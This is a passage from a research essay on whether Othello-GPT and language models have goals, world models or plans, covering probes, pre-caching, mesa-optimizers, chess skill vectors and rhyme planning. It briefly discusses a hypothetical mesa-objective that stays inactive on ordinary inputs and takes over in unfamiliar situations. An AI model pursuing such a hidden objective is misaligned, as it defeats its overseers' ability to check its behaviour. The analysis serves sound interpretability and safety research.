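That wider condition still excludes playing to win. The colour of C1 is worth representing early because it will help determine the legal moves later. Knowing which move is strongest does not help predict any move, on this turn or any other. Pre-caching therefore gives the model no reason to evaluate moves, and circuit sharing cannot spread an evaluation from another position, because there is no position where it would be useful.

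Some information about an Othello position is useful for tracking the score but not for predicting legal moves. Late in a game, for example, a disc may lie on a row, a column and two diagonals that are all full. No later move can flip it, and its colour can no longer affect whether a move is legal, but it still counts in the final score. A network would need to retain that colour to track the score but not to predict legal moves, although circuit sharing might preserve it anyway.

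For the same reason, finding information about the score in the activations would not be enough to show that the network has an aim. The network represents each square as "mine" or "theirs" along a fixed direction, so adding up those directions gives a rough measure of which player has more discs. This measure is a feature by Rofin and colleagues' definition, and a linear probe should find it whether or not the network ever computes it. An imperfect network might use it as a clue to legality, because a player with few discs often has many opposing discs to outflank. The measure would serve as a goal only if the network favoured moves because they gave one side more discs.

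Pre-caching is a better reason to expect representations of the future than to expect goals. While processing one turn, the network could work out which discs each legal move would flip, and on the next turn it could look up the result for the move that was made. This would require a transition model, and training on random games would reward it if it made later board states more accurate. The earlier conclusion that such games give no reason to consider later positions therefore holds for predicting the present move, but not necessarily for preparing to predict later ones. The network would still be calculating consequences without preferring any of them. Rofin and colleagues probed only for the current board, so their experiment does not show whether anything like this happens.

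### Preparing for later tokens is not the same as predicting them

It might seem that a network that stores information for later use must be planning in some sense. Rofin and colleagues looked into this in Gemma 2, a language model from Google, using the version with about 2 billion weights. Retraining it to follow the gradients would have cost too much, so they estimated from the finished model how strongly each feature serves later positions. They removed a feature at one position and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If d₁ is the change in the prediction of the next token, and d₂, d₃ and so on are the changes in later predictions, the measure is

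Q = (d₂ + d₃ + …) / d₁.

A feature with a high Q mostly affects later predictions, which suggests pre-caching. The ratio Q describes the trained model and its immediate surroundings, not its whole training history. Features with very high or very low Q were more often related to code and other formal material than those in the middle.

Rofin and colleagues then trained a simple linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the activations at the current position. Features with a high Q contributed less to these predictions than features used mainly to predict the next token, and the correlation between Q and contribution was negative at every distance. If pre-cached features made future tokens predictable, they should have contributed the most.

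They regard this as strong evidence for what earlier researchers called the breadcrumbs hypothesis. It holds that later tokens can be predicted from a model's present activations because the features the model needs for the next token tend to resemble those it needs for later ones, without any deliberate preparation. For example, a model writing about a football match uses the topic to predict the next word, and the topic also helps predict the word five places later.

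The finding is a correlation across the features of a single model, and a linear map could miss a plan that is encoded nonlinearly. It doesn't rule out planning in language models, which other researchers have observed in a larger one. But it is evidence against equating pre-caching with planning. Even if a probe can read a future token from the activations, or a feature serves later positions, that doesn't show that the model chose the present token based on the later one.

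### No incentive, no evidence and evidence of absence

The dispute over what Othello-GPT "cares about" is hard to settle partly because the claim that it has no goals can mean several things: that training did not favor forming goals, that no one has found evidence of goals in the network, or that there is evidence it has none.

The argument from random legal games supports the claim about incentives, at least for goals that concern the outcome of the game. Rofin and colleagues strengthen the argument by covering every route by which the loss can shape a feature, all of which begin with a prediction of some next move. Random starting weights are another possible source of structure, since even an untrained network's activations carry some information about the board. But search requires many weights to work together, which is extremely unlikely to happen without selection.

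The board model is not evidence of goals, since training to predict legal moves is enough to produce one. Other findings have to be assessed separately. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports neurons that respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, and suggests that they raise or lower the probability of certain squares at different stages of the game. A neuron that favoured corners late in the game would help predict legal moves, because corners are more likely to be legal then. It would not by itself be evidence of a strategy for winning, even though strong players value corners because discs there cannot be turned over.

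Evidence that the network has no goals must be an observation that would be less likely if it had them. The argument from the training objective makes goals improbable before anyone looks inside the network, but it is not such an observation because it concerns only the training. The commenter was right that one cannot deduce the absence of goals from the training objective, and Nanda was right to add "probably".

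The network itself provides some evidence that it has no desire to win. If such a desire affected its predictions, they would favor some legal moves over others, but they are nearly even. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes neurons in the last layer that lower the probability of legal moves. Switching them off raised the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 15%. The paper's hypothesis is that these neurons help keep the distribution uniform. If so, part of the network reduces the differences between legal moves that pursuing a goal would require.

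Predictions cannot rule out neurons that evaluate positions without affecting the output. Only a fairly complete account of the network's workings could do that, and the existing accounts have gaps. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* lists 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For about 75% of them, neurons in three of the later layers detect the pattern, or one of a few others that allow the same move, almost without error. A looser standard raises this to about 91%. The same report describes a circuit that tells empty squares from full ones. The network used it in all 50 games examined, but the researchers did not check whether the network had other ways to do this. These results show that the network contains machinery for legal moves, but they leave some of its other machinery unexplained.

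A mesa-objective has to guide the network's choice of output, so neurons that evaluate the board without ever affecting the output do not count as one. The concern is an objective that stays inactive on ordinary games and takes over in other situations, as the preference for red things did when the doors turned blue. Li's team tested one kind of unfamiliar situation, boards that no legal game can reach, and the network still predicted legal moves. But they checked only which moves ranked highest, so the test would not have detected a preference for some legal moves over others.

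## Whether a board model counts as evidence of a planner

The board model cannot prove that Othello-GPT plans, but it could be evidence of planning, since a planner would also need one. The strength of this evidence depends on what else a planner needs and on how often a network that does not plan would have a board model anyway.

### The parts of a planner

Researchers often call the board model a "world model", which can make it sound closer to planning than it is. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people have used the term for learned simulators, video generators, models of how an environment changes, and models that predict actions along with observations. It also lists how an environment's states change and what consequences actions have as separate kinds of knowledge an agent may have.

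An Othello planner needs a representation of the current board, a transition model, a search and an objective. Suppose Black opens at C4, which leaves four black discs and a white one on E5. White can reply at C3, C5 or E3. The transition model works out the board after each reply, and the search uses the objective to rank these three boards. Counting discs would not help here, since every reply leaves three discs of each colour. If the objective is to leave Black as few legal moves as possible, White should play C3, which leaves four instead of five. With the opposite objective, White would reject C3, even though the board, transition model and search are the same.

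| Component | What it provides | Did the probes and edits test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Board tracking | The colour of every square now | Yes |
| Transition model | The board after a move not yet played | No |
| Search | A comparison of several candidate moves | No |
| Objective | A ranking of the results | No |

The experiments by Li and colleagues and the simpler ones by Nanda and colleagues concern only the current board. They show that the network uses its record of the position to find legal moves, but not whether it computes the consequences of any of those moves.

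The transition model is the least clear case. Othello-GPT must somehow compute the effects of moves, because it derives the board from a list of them. An outside program could even use it as a transition model by adding each candidate move to the transcript, reading the resulting board with a probe, and comparing the results. But the program would be doing the search, and the network would be processing each candidate as a move already in the game. To plan itself, the network would have to represent a later board while still predicting the present move, and that representation would have to affect the prediction.

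### What capable agents have to learn

A planner needs some model of its world, so a network with a board model meets one precondition for planning. Othello-GPT also shows that training on prediction can teach a network more than which symbols tend to follow which. A sceptic can therefore no longer cite that supposed limit as the reason such training never leads to planning.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a precise version of the claim that capable agents need a model. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that the agent sees the current state. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which stays fixed over time, and every state can be reached from every other.

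The agent receives a goal as part of its input and chooses its actions deterministically based on that goal. A simple goal might be to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Composite goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the largest number of simple goals that the agent may have to achieve in sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every composite goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

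The theorem states that the behaviour of any such agent, for n greater than 1, determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices between incompatible goals. To find how often an action leads to a certain state, we can ask the agent to try the action n times and aim for either at most k successes or more than k, whichever it prefers. A competent agent picks the more likely option, so the value of k at which its choice switches indicates the probability. This method doesn't require the agent to state its beliefs or anyone to inspect its internals.

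If a transition has probability 0.5, an agent that does as well as possible on all goals up to depth 101 lets us estimate that probability to within about 0.07. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the margin grows to about 0.22. At that same rate on goals up to depth 10,001, the margin falls to about 0.02. An agent that usually fails at very long tasks must therefore still have learned a good deal about its environment if it achieves at least a tenth of the best possible success rate.

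Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. They trained the agents on sequences of random actions in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With more training data, the agents could handle longer goals, and the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly as the theorem predicts, although every agent failed completely at some goals. Random experience can therefore be enough to prepare a system to pursue goals, provided that the system can also take in a goal and act on it, but Othello-GPT has no input for a goal.

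The theorem shows that a system competent at pursuing goals must have a world model, but a system can have a world model without being competent at pursuing goals. For example, a program that implements the rules of Othello has a perfect transition model and pursues no goals. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also mention proposals to make AI safer by building passive oracles, which are essentially world models, instead of agents. These proposals assume that a world model can exist without an agent.

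The theorem and the Othello result also concern different kinds of model. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities, and they contrast this with work such as that of Li and colleagues, which looks for "representations of the environment state alone". Their agents see the state and have to learn what actions do to it. Othello-GPT does not see the state and has to reconstruct it, so it could need a board model without having any long-term goal. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals all concern the very next step, even perfect behaviour gives no information about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original result to agents that do not see the whole state, but it still does not show that a system with a world model is a capable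 agent.

Othello also fails one of the assumptions. Discs never leave the board, so no position can lead back to an earlier one. An easy fix is to start a new game whenever one ends and have the agent move for both sides. Every transition then has a probability of 0 or 1, which makes the error bound zero. An agent that could reliably reach many different kinds of Othello position on request would therefore need to have learned exactly what each move does. Reaching positions on request would be a much more demanding test than predicting legal moves.

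### From a model to a plan

STRIPS, a standard notation in AI planning, makes it easy to see what a program needs before it can plan. A state is a set of facts. Each action has a list of preconditions, a list of facts that it adds and a list of facts that it deletes. If action a is possible in state s, the next state is

f(a, s) = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a),

that is, the old facts plus the added ones, minus the deleted ones. To stack block A on block B, for example, a gripper must be holding A, and B must have nothing on top of it. Afterwards A is on B, A has nothing on top of it, and the gripper is empty. A planning problem consists of these action descriptions together with a starting state and the facts that must hold at the end.

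Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, tested whether a transformer can learn such a model from sequences of actions alone. They used five domains, including block stacking, sliding-tile puzzles and package delivery, and trained each network on 100,000 random sequences. At each step the generator was equally likely to pick a possible or an impossible action, and the network learned to tell them apart. The task closely resembles Othello-GPT's, since the network learns which actions are allowed, not which are useful.

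A planner cannot yet use a network that can only tell which actions are possible. The researchers therefore added test actions, each possible only when a particular fact holds, and trained the network on those as well. They reconstructed the states along each sequence by checking, after every step, which test actions the network classified as possible. They then counted a fact as a precondition of an action if it held before at least 95% of that action's occurrences, and took the most frequent changes as the action's effects. They gave the resulting model to an existing planning program, along with new starting states and goals.

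In the larger version of each domain, this procedure solved 98% of the maze problems and all the problems in the other four domains. It worked even with ordinary transformers that judged every action correctly in only about 24% to 58% of longer sequences, as long as the researchers extracted the model from short ones. This is good evidence that learning from aimless behaviour can produce most of what a planner needs, and it strengthens the case for taking board models seriously. Anyone with an accurate transition model can add a goal and a search without further training.

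In the work of Núñez-Molina and colleagues, the planning program supplied the search, the researchers supplied the goals, and the networks supplied information about states and actions. The plans are therefore not evidence that the networks searched or had goals. Othello-GPT is further from planning, because Li and colleagues read out board states from it, not a description of what each move does. That description would also be more complicated in Othello than a STRIPS action, because the discs a move turns over depend on the rest of the board.

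A planner also needs a model that stays coherent over many steps, and next-move tests can miss incoherence. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues give the example of a simplified Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but if each column can hold 1,000 discs, it predicts a valid move in more than 99% of states. Vafa and colleagues instead test whether a network accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and different ones after sequences that lead to different states. Transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan nearly always proposed a valid turn, but the street map implied by their predictions contained impossible streets, and their routes became unreliable when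 the researchers added detours. The paper reports that models trained on Othello can also perform very well on some tasks while being far from recovering the true world model. The board information that Othello-GPT uses to find legal moves may therefore not be reliable enough for a search several moves deep, where errors accumulate.

### How far the board model shifts the odds

A precondition is good evidence of a property only if it is rare among things that lack that property. All concert pianists have hands, but so does almost everyone else, so having hands hardly suggests that someone is a concert pianist. Similarly, a board model is weak evidence that a network plans, because it is just as useful to a network that only predicts legal moves.

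Suppose that, before looking inside Othello-GPT, someone thinks there is a 5% chance that it plans. They expect to find a board model with probability 0.99 if it does and 0.95 if it does not. These numbers are invented, but the second one should be high, since the legal moves depend on the board. After finding a board model, the probability that the network plans is

(0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0495 / 0.952 ≈ 0.052.

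The finding raises the probability from 5% to about 5.2%. A different prior would not make it much more informative, because the finding multiplies any prior odds by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.

Not finding a board model would have been more informative. The probability of planning would then have fallen to

(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.010,

or about 1%. This is how evidence about a precondition usually works: the result could have counted heavily against planning, and it did not.

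People who disagree about Othello-GPT may be disagreeing about the figure of 0.95, the probability that a predictor without planning would form a board model. Someone who believed in 2022 that predictors learn only surface patterns might have put it at 0.20, and the same finding would then raise their probability of planning from 5% to about 21%. But the finding could also mean that they were wrong about predictors, and the arithmetic of random legal games supports that explanation. Anyone who accepts it should revise the 0.20 upwards, which removes most of the apparent evidence for planning.

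A finding is strong evidence of a planner only if it is much more common in planners than in legal-move predictors. Suppose researchers found that the activations represent the board after a candidate move, and that changing this representation changed the network's choice of move. If this result had a probability of 0.5 in a planner and 0.01 in a network that does not plan, it would raise the probability that the network is a planner from the same 5% to about 72%. Researchers have reported look-ahead of this general kind in networks that play chess.

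### Winning without a model of the game

The figure of 0.99 is also open to doubt, because a strong player may not need a complete board model. In the comments on Nanda's informal account of his work, a reader suggested taking a network that had learned to predict legal moves, freezing its weights, and training extra layers on top to play well, so that the player would have to use the board model. Nanda replied that this might work, but that the player could also bypass the board model if it learned more efficient shortcuts.

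The pseudonymous writer gwern went further and predicted that the idea would fail in the limit of perfect training, arguing that training for reward favours modelling the world only as far as this increases the reward. In a version of Othello where a player can win by pressing a button on the first turn, the optimal player presses it and learns nothing about discs, lines or legal moves. A more realistic example from gwern is chess endgame tables, which list the best move for every position with only a few pieces left. A program that looks up its moves in these tables plays perfectly and far better than any human. The program that built the tables had to work out what follows from each move, but none of that reasoning remains in the finished tables.

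The player with the button does not need the board at all. A player using an endgame table has to look up the exact position, but needs no transition model or search. Both are strong players that do not plan, in the sense used above, so success at a game does not by itself establish that a player searches.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who posts as TurnTrout, doubted that the limit matters for systems that people will build, because developers usually stop training well before a network becomes optimal. He added that many settings of the weights can produce the same optimal play, some using a world model and others using heuristics, so facts about optimal behaviour do not determine which settings training finds. The exchange was part of a longer disagreement. According to the LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Turner had argued that trained systems will often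 not aim at reward, and gwern had replied that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimize for it.

The two disagreed less about incomplete training than it seemed. gwern expected a large language model controlling a robot to keep most of its knowledge of the world, because it has plenty of capacity and training would never go far enough to remove that knowledge. A smaller model specialized for the same robot might well lose it. gwern also thought Othello was simple enough that this loss had already happened, and cited the poorer board model in the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. But that network was trained to predict human players' moves and never received a reward for winning, so it does not show what happens when training for reward approaches its limit.

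None of this contradicts the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to agents that can achieve many different goals in the same environment. The player with the button has only one goal. If the player also had to fill a particular corner, or to lose by exactly two discs, the button would help little. An agent can do one task well by using a shortcut, but doing without a model gets harder as the tasks become more varied.

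Given this debate, a planner might be less likely than a legal-move predictor to represent the whole board, because it could neglect squares that do not affect its choice of move. In the calculation above, if the chance of finding a full board model in a planner were 0.80 instead of 0.99, finding one would lower the probability of planning from 5% to about 4.2%. The case for a drop is only suggestive, since real training stops short of the limit, but we can't assume that a better board model always makes planning more likely.

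### Producing two legal moves

Generating several moves in a row can look like a more direct test of planning. If researchers ask a network for the next two moves of a game and count how often both are legal, success might seem to require thinking ahead, because the second move has to fit the board that the first one creates.

It does not, because of how these networks produce sequences. The network predicts a first move, which then becomes part of the transcript, and it predicts the second move from the longer transcript. If h is the game so far, the probability of the pair is

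p(m₁, m₂ | h) = p(m₁ | h) · p(m₂ | h, m₁).

Each factor is an ordinary next-move prediction. When the network predicts m₂, m₁ has already been played, so the network again has to track only the present board. If it predicts an illegal move with probability e each time, and the errors are independent, then the pair contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − e)², or about 2e. An error rate of 0.01% for one move would give about 0.02% for two. A much higher rate would suggest that the network has trouble with positions that result from its own moves, and a low rate would show only that it has no such trouble.

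The program that generated Othello-GPT's training games would get a perfect score on this test. It can produce two or sixty legal moves in a row by picking each one at random from the legal options, without considering later moves. The test therefore cannot distinguish planning from rule-following, however low the error rates are.

The test becomes harder if the network has to give the second move without adding its first to the transcript. It would then need a transition model to work out internally what the first move does. But it could still pick both moves at random from the legal ones, so passing the test would not show that it searches or has an objective.

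The second move is evidence of planning only if it influences the choice of the first. Suppose Black must choose an opening move that lets White reply at F6. Only two of the four legal openings, E6 and F5, allow this. After C4 or D3, a white disc at F6 would not trap any black discs, so White cannot play there. A player can find the right openings by working out the board after each candidate and checking White's replies. A network could also memorize the answer, since there are only four openings, so researchers would have to use positions that it had not seen in training.

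## Models that predict the moves and words of people with aims

The argument from random legal games works only because nobody in those games was trying to achieve anything. Most training data is different, since Othello champions play to win and writers often choose a word because of one that comes later. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the presence of humans makes a mesa-optimizer more likely. Humans often act as optimizers, so a system that predicts them well probably has to reason about optimization, and it could then use the same machinery to do its own optimizing. Predicting a person's decisions might even require something like human judgment, "complete with internal motives". This can apply even when the task doesn't mention people, because a model of people is a useful basis for predicting data that people produced.

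Hubinger and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, without an experiment. It makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a network trained on data from people who plan is rewarded for working out where their plans lead. The second is that a network which does this acquires aims of its own.

### What the loss rewards when players try to win

The first claim follows from the same arithmetic as before. As an invented example, suppose a position has eight legal moves, and expert players choose the strongest one 60% of the time and otherwise pick evenly among the rest. A network that can only tell legal moves from illegal ones has an average loss of log 8, or about 2.08 nats. A network that can also identify the strongest move can reach about 1.45. A preference for strong moves therefore improves the predictions by 0.63 nats here, whereas it made them worse in random games.

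Part of this improvement takes little computation. If a rule of thumb, such as taking a corner whenever possible, picks out the strongest move in half of all positions, a network that uses it can reach about 1.94 nats. The network can gain the other 0.49 nats through any computation that finds the strongest move in the remaining positions, such as looking ahead or applying more rules of thumb.

Premises 2 to 4 of the argument fail for games between experts, because the moves are not random, the best prediction depends on more than legality, and ranking the legal moves lowers the loss. This does not prove that a network trained on such games looks ahead, but the training data give no reason to think that it doesn't.

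### Othello-GPT on championship games

Li and colleagues collected 7,605 championship games from one website and 132,921 from another. They trained their second network on four fifths of these games and kept the rest for validation. Its most probable next move was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the network trained on random games. Nonlinear probes read the board from the second network most accurately after the fourth layer, with an error of 9.4%. The lowest error for the network trained on random games was 1.7%.

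To compare what the two networks base their predictions on, Li and colleagues used the maps mentioned earlier, which they call latent saliency maps and make by editing one square at a time in the activations. If p₀ is the probability of the predicted move before any edit and pₛ its probability after an edit to square s, the saliency of the square is

Sₛ = p₀ − pₛ,

which is large if the prediction depends on what the network represents at that square. They then subtract the average over the board and colour each square by the result.

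The maps can miss squares that make a move legal. If a move outflanks discs along two lines, it stays legal when either line is broken, so no single edit lowers its probability much. Apart from such cases, the maps for the network trained on random games pick out the squares that make the move legal. In the maps for the championship network, those squares typically have high values too, but so do many others. Li and colleagues find this unsurprising, since expert moves depend on complex features of the whole board. They make a stronger claim in the caption to the maps, where they write that this network learns to make "strategically good" moves.

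The paper reports no test of whether the network's moves are good, such as games against an opponent or a comparison of its choices with those of a strong Othello program. The maps cannot replace such a test. They rely on a probe that is wrong about nearly one square in ten, so an edit meant for one disc may disturb the representation of others and make the map look more spread out than it should. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, also notes that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried their simpler probes and edits on a network trained on human games. Even a map without such errors would show only that distant discs influence the prediction. A habit of playing next to a corner one already holds would produce that pattern without any look-ahead.

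Comparing the two networks is also difficult because Li and colleagues changed both the kind of games and their number. One network learned from 20 million random games and the other from about 112,000 championship games. In *Large language models learn to represent the world*, the LessWrong author gjm at first read the illegal moves as a sign that the network was too small to capture both the rules and good strategy. In a later review of the post, gjm called this a substantial error and attributed most of the difference to the number of games. Expert games also contain fewer kinds of position, and fewer of the legal moves in each. Separating these effects would require training a network on 112,000 random games. Without that comparison, the championship network's poorer board model is weak evidence of how purposeful play affects a network.

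*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* reports a test of the championship network on 1,000 games made of random legal moves, many of which lead to positions that experts would never reach. The network produced a legal next move 95% of the time on average, about the same as on championship games. Its accuracy was lowest after the opening but still in the first half of the game. After 15 moves, for example, it produced a legal move 88% of the time. The researchers suspect that memorized statistics help in the opening, where there are few legal moves.

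The network had therefore learned rules that mostly hold outside expert play. Counting legal moves cannot show whether it had learned anything about winning, because the best and worst legal moves score the same. A more useful test, which Karvonen ran in chess, is how well a network plays from positions that a strong player would not have reached.

### A chess network that also imitates weak players

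Karvonen suspected that the championship network had been trained on too few games. He trained two transformers on 16 million human games from the chess website Lichess to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The smaller had 8 layers and 25 million weights, like Othello-GPT, and the larger had 16 layers and 50 million weights. Training did not reward winning, and the networks received no information about the rules.

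The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy. So a network can form an accurate board model from purposeful games if there are enough of them. This supports gjm's correction, although chess and Othello differ in other ways.

Unlike Li and colleagues, Karvonen measured playing strength. He had the networks play Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at its lowest setting, rated about 1,300 Elo. The larger network scored 64%, counting draws as half a win. That score implies a rating about 100 points above the opponent's, so the network played at roughly 1,400, below the 1,690 average of the games it learned from. In a random sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying games it had learned from.

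Training a network to predict the moves of people who try to win can therefore produce a network that wins games. Karvonen looked inside the network for an estimate of the players' skill, because strong and weak players choose different moves. A linear probe could tell from the activations whether the white player was rated below 1,550 or above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained copy of the network. He did not look for representations of future positions, and how the network finds its moves cannot be determined from its score.

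Karvonen then tried to change this estimate inside the network. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one to get a "skill vector". Adding this vector to the activations should make the network predict the moves of stronger players, and subtracting it should make the network predict those of weaker players. He tried this in ordinary games and in games that began with 20 random moves. The table gives the larger network's score against Stockfish over 5,000 games in each condition.

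| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

After a random opening, the network's score falls from 69.6% to 16.7%. Karvonen suggests that the network treats the random moves as the work of weak players and predicts more weak moves. His skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4% of games with random openings as low-skill. Bad luck does not explain the drop, because random moves by both sides should not favour Stockfish on average. Unfamiliar positions could explain part of it, but adding a single vector restores about half of the loss, so the network could have played much better than it did.

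This is the best evidence in these experiments on whether imitation training gave a network the aim of winning, and it suggests that the training did not. From a bad position, the network plays about as badly as the people who would normally reach it, which is what next-token prediction rewards, whereas a player who wanted to win would play as well as possible. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the network's behavioural objective is to continue the game as its apparent players would, so it wins only when they would.

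The network still needs information about which moves stronger players prefer, because it plays better or worse depending on how skilled the players appear to be. Othello-GPT has no reason to learn this from predicting random legal games. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network works out the board and a range of likely moves while separately estimating the players' skill, and that this estimate affects which of the moves it chooses in the last layers. Such a comparison of moves could be part of a search, but it could equally consist of learned associations between positions and the moves that players of each strength tend to make.

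This kind of network easily takes on the style of particular players. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) further trained copies of Karvonen's larger network, each on roughly 960 to 8,800 games by a single grandmaster, and computed the loss only on that grandmaster's moves. Every copy did better against Stockfish than the original network. The loss still measured only prediction, so the improvement came from changing whom the network imitated. Networks that learn from rewards for winning or from a chess engine's evaluations differ because their training signal depends on how good a move is.

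### Rhymes represented before the line begins

Text gives a network a similar reason to anticipate where a writer is going. Suppose that the text so far is h, the next word is w, and e stands for the word that will end the line. The probability of the next word is then

p(w | h) = Σ p(e | h) · p(w | h, e), summed over the possible endings e.

If a poet chose the ending first and wrote the line to fit it, estimating the ending is a good way to predict the words before it. The formula also holds for random Othello games, with e as some later move, but there the left side is one divided by the number of legal moves, so considering later moves doesn't improve the prediction.

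English grammar provides a short example. Suppose the next noun after "Someone who handles financial records is" will be "accountant" with probability 0.7, "auditor" with probability 0.1 and "bookkeeper" with probability 0.2. The word before the noun should then be "an" with probability 0.8, so a network with some information about the noun can predict the article better. This differs from pre-caching, in which a feature helps only at a later position.

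Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found such a representation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write the line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end.

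To study the model's internal computations, the researchers trained a second network to imitate them using 30 million units called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model became more likely to end the second line with "habit" and also changed the words before it. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

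In a further test, the researchers inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases and usually wrote a line that led up to it. For the carrot couplet, they also tried the same kind of change at other positions, but it worked only at the line break.

These interventions are much stronger evidence of planning than the ability to read a future word from the activations. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or their method misses some of the features. They also call their examples a biased selection of successes, because the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Companies usually train finished products like Claude 3.5 Haiku further after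 next-token prediction, so this result alone does not show which part of the training produced the planning.

### How researchers tell planning from improvisation

Later studies have tried to replace such examples with general tests. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for saying that a model plans. A representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning), and the same representation must cause the model to produce a context in which the word fits (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an early representation of Austin may cause the last word, but it probably has no influence on "is", which would follow anyway, so only the first condition would hold. They object to the common practice of calling a model a planner because a probe can predict its future words, since a program that prints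 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has perfectly predictable output but no plan.

Hanna and Ameisen applied these conditions to Alibaba's Qwen-3 language models. One task was to choose between "a" and "an" before a predictable noun. The smallest models always predicted "a". Only the model with 14 billion weights reliably predicted "an" where it was correct, using features for the coming noun. Switching these features off made "an" less likely. In the middle-sized models, which often got it wrong, making the features five times stronger raised the probability of the right answer. When the researchers blocked the indirect effects of the feature for "accountant", most of its influence on "an" disappeared. The influence therefore could not be explained by the feature resembling the word "an" closely enough to promote it directly.

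Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use a similar pair of criteria in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. A feature counts as part of a plan if it points towards a particular future word and if suppressing it early changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and makes the future word disappear. A feature that influences the future word only at the last moment suggests improvisation. They gave the carrot couplet to the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both criteria. Features for "habit" began to matter only at the final word, where cues about sound and meaning combined. Two models can therefore both produce a good rhyme when only one planned it, so the finished text is poor evidence of planning.

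The studies disagree about how common planned rhymes are. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and concluded that all of them plan. They computed the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme sound and lines with another, then added it at a single position near the end of the first line. This changed the second line's rhyme and often the words leading up to the rhyme. In one example, Gemma 2 continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

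They also checked whether the earlier words of a line lead up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked each model to supply the missing word. All the models supplied a word with the original rhyme sound more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt now required a rhyme.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied three families of models and reached a more sceptical conclusion. In all three, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, more reliably in larger models. But when they replaced those activations, only the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 changed its rhyme. The others kept drawing on the last word of the first line while they wrote the second. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme early but rarely use it to shape the rest of the line.

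Part of the disagreement may come from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues chose the position that worked best for each model, and changes at the last word of the first line worked consistently. A model that looks back at that word whenever it needs the rhyme would also rhyme differently after such a change, even if it had stored no plan at the line break. The studies also count different things as a plan, and a rhyme sound is a looser target than a particular word. There is good evidence that some models plan a few words ahead, but it does not support the claim that every model plans whole lines of verse.

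Some of this planning comes from next-token prediction alone. Maar and colleagues tested most of their models both before and after the further training that turns them into assistants. Nainani and colleagues compared the two versions of Gemma 2 on short programming tasks, 13 that the assistant version solved by planning and 11 that it solved by improvising. The base version, which lacked this further training, often planned too, though less well. It solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones.

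In one case the program had to compute a number from a formula containing the factor n + 2. Both versions had features for the upcoming "2", but the base version also had features for a minus sign, which belonged to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the base version wrote the right formula. They conclude that the further training refined an ability the base version already had.

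### Following a plan without having an aim

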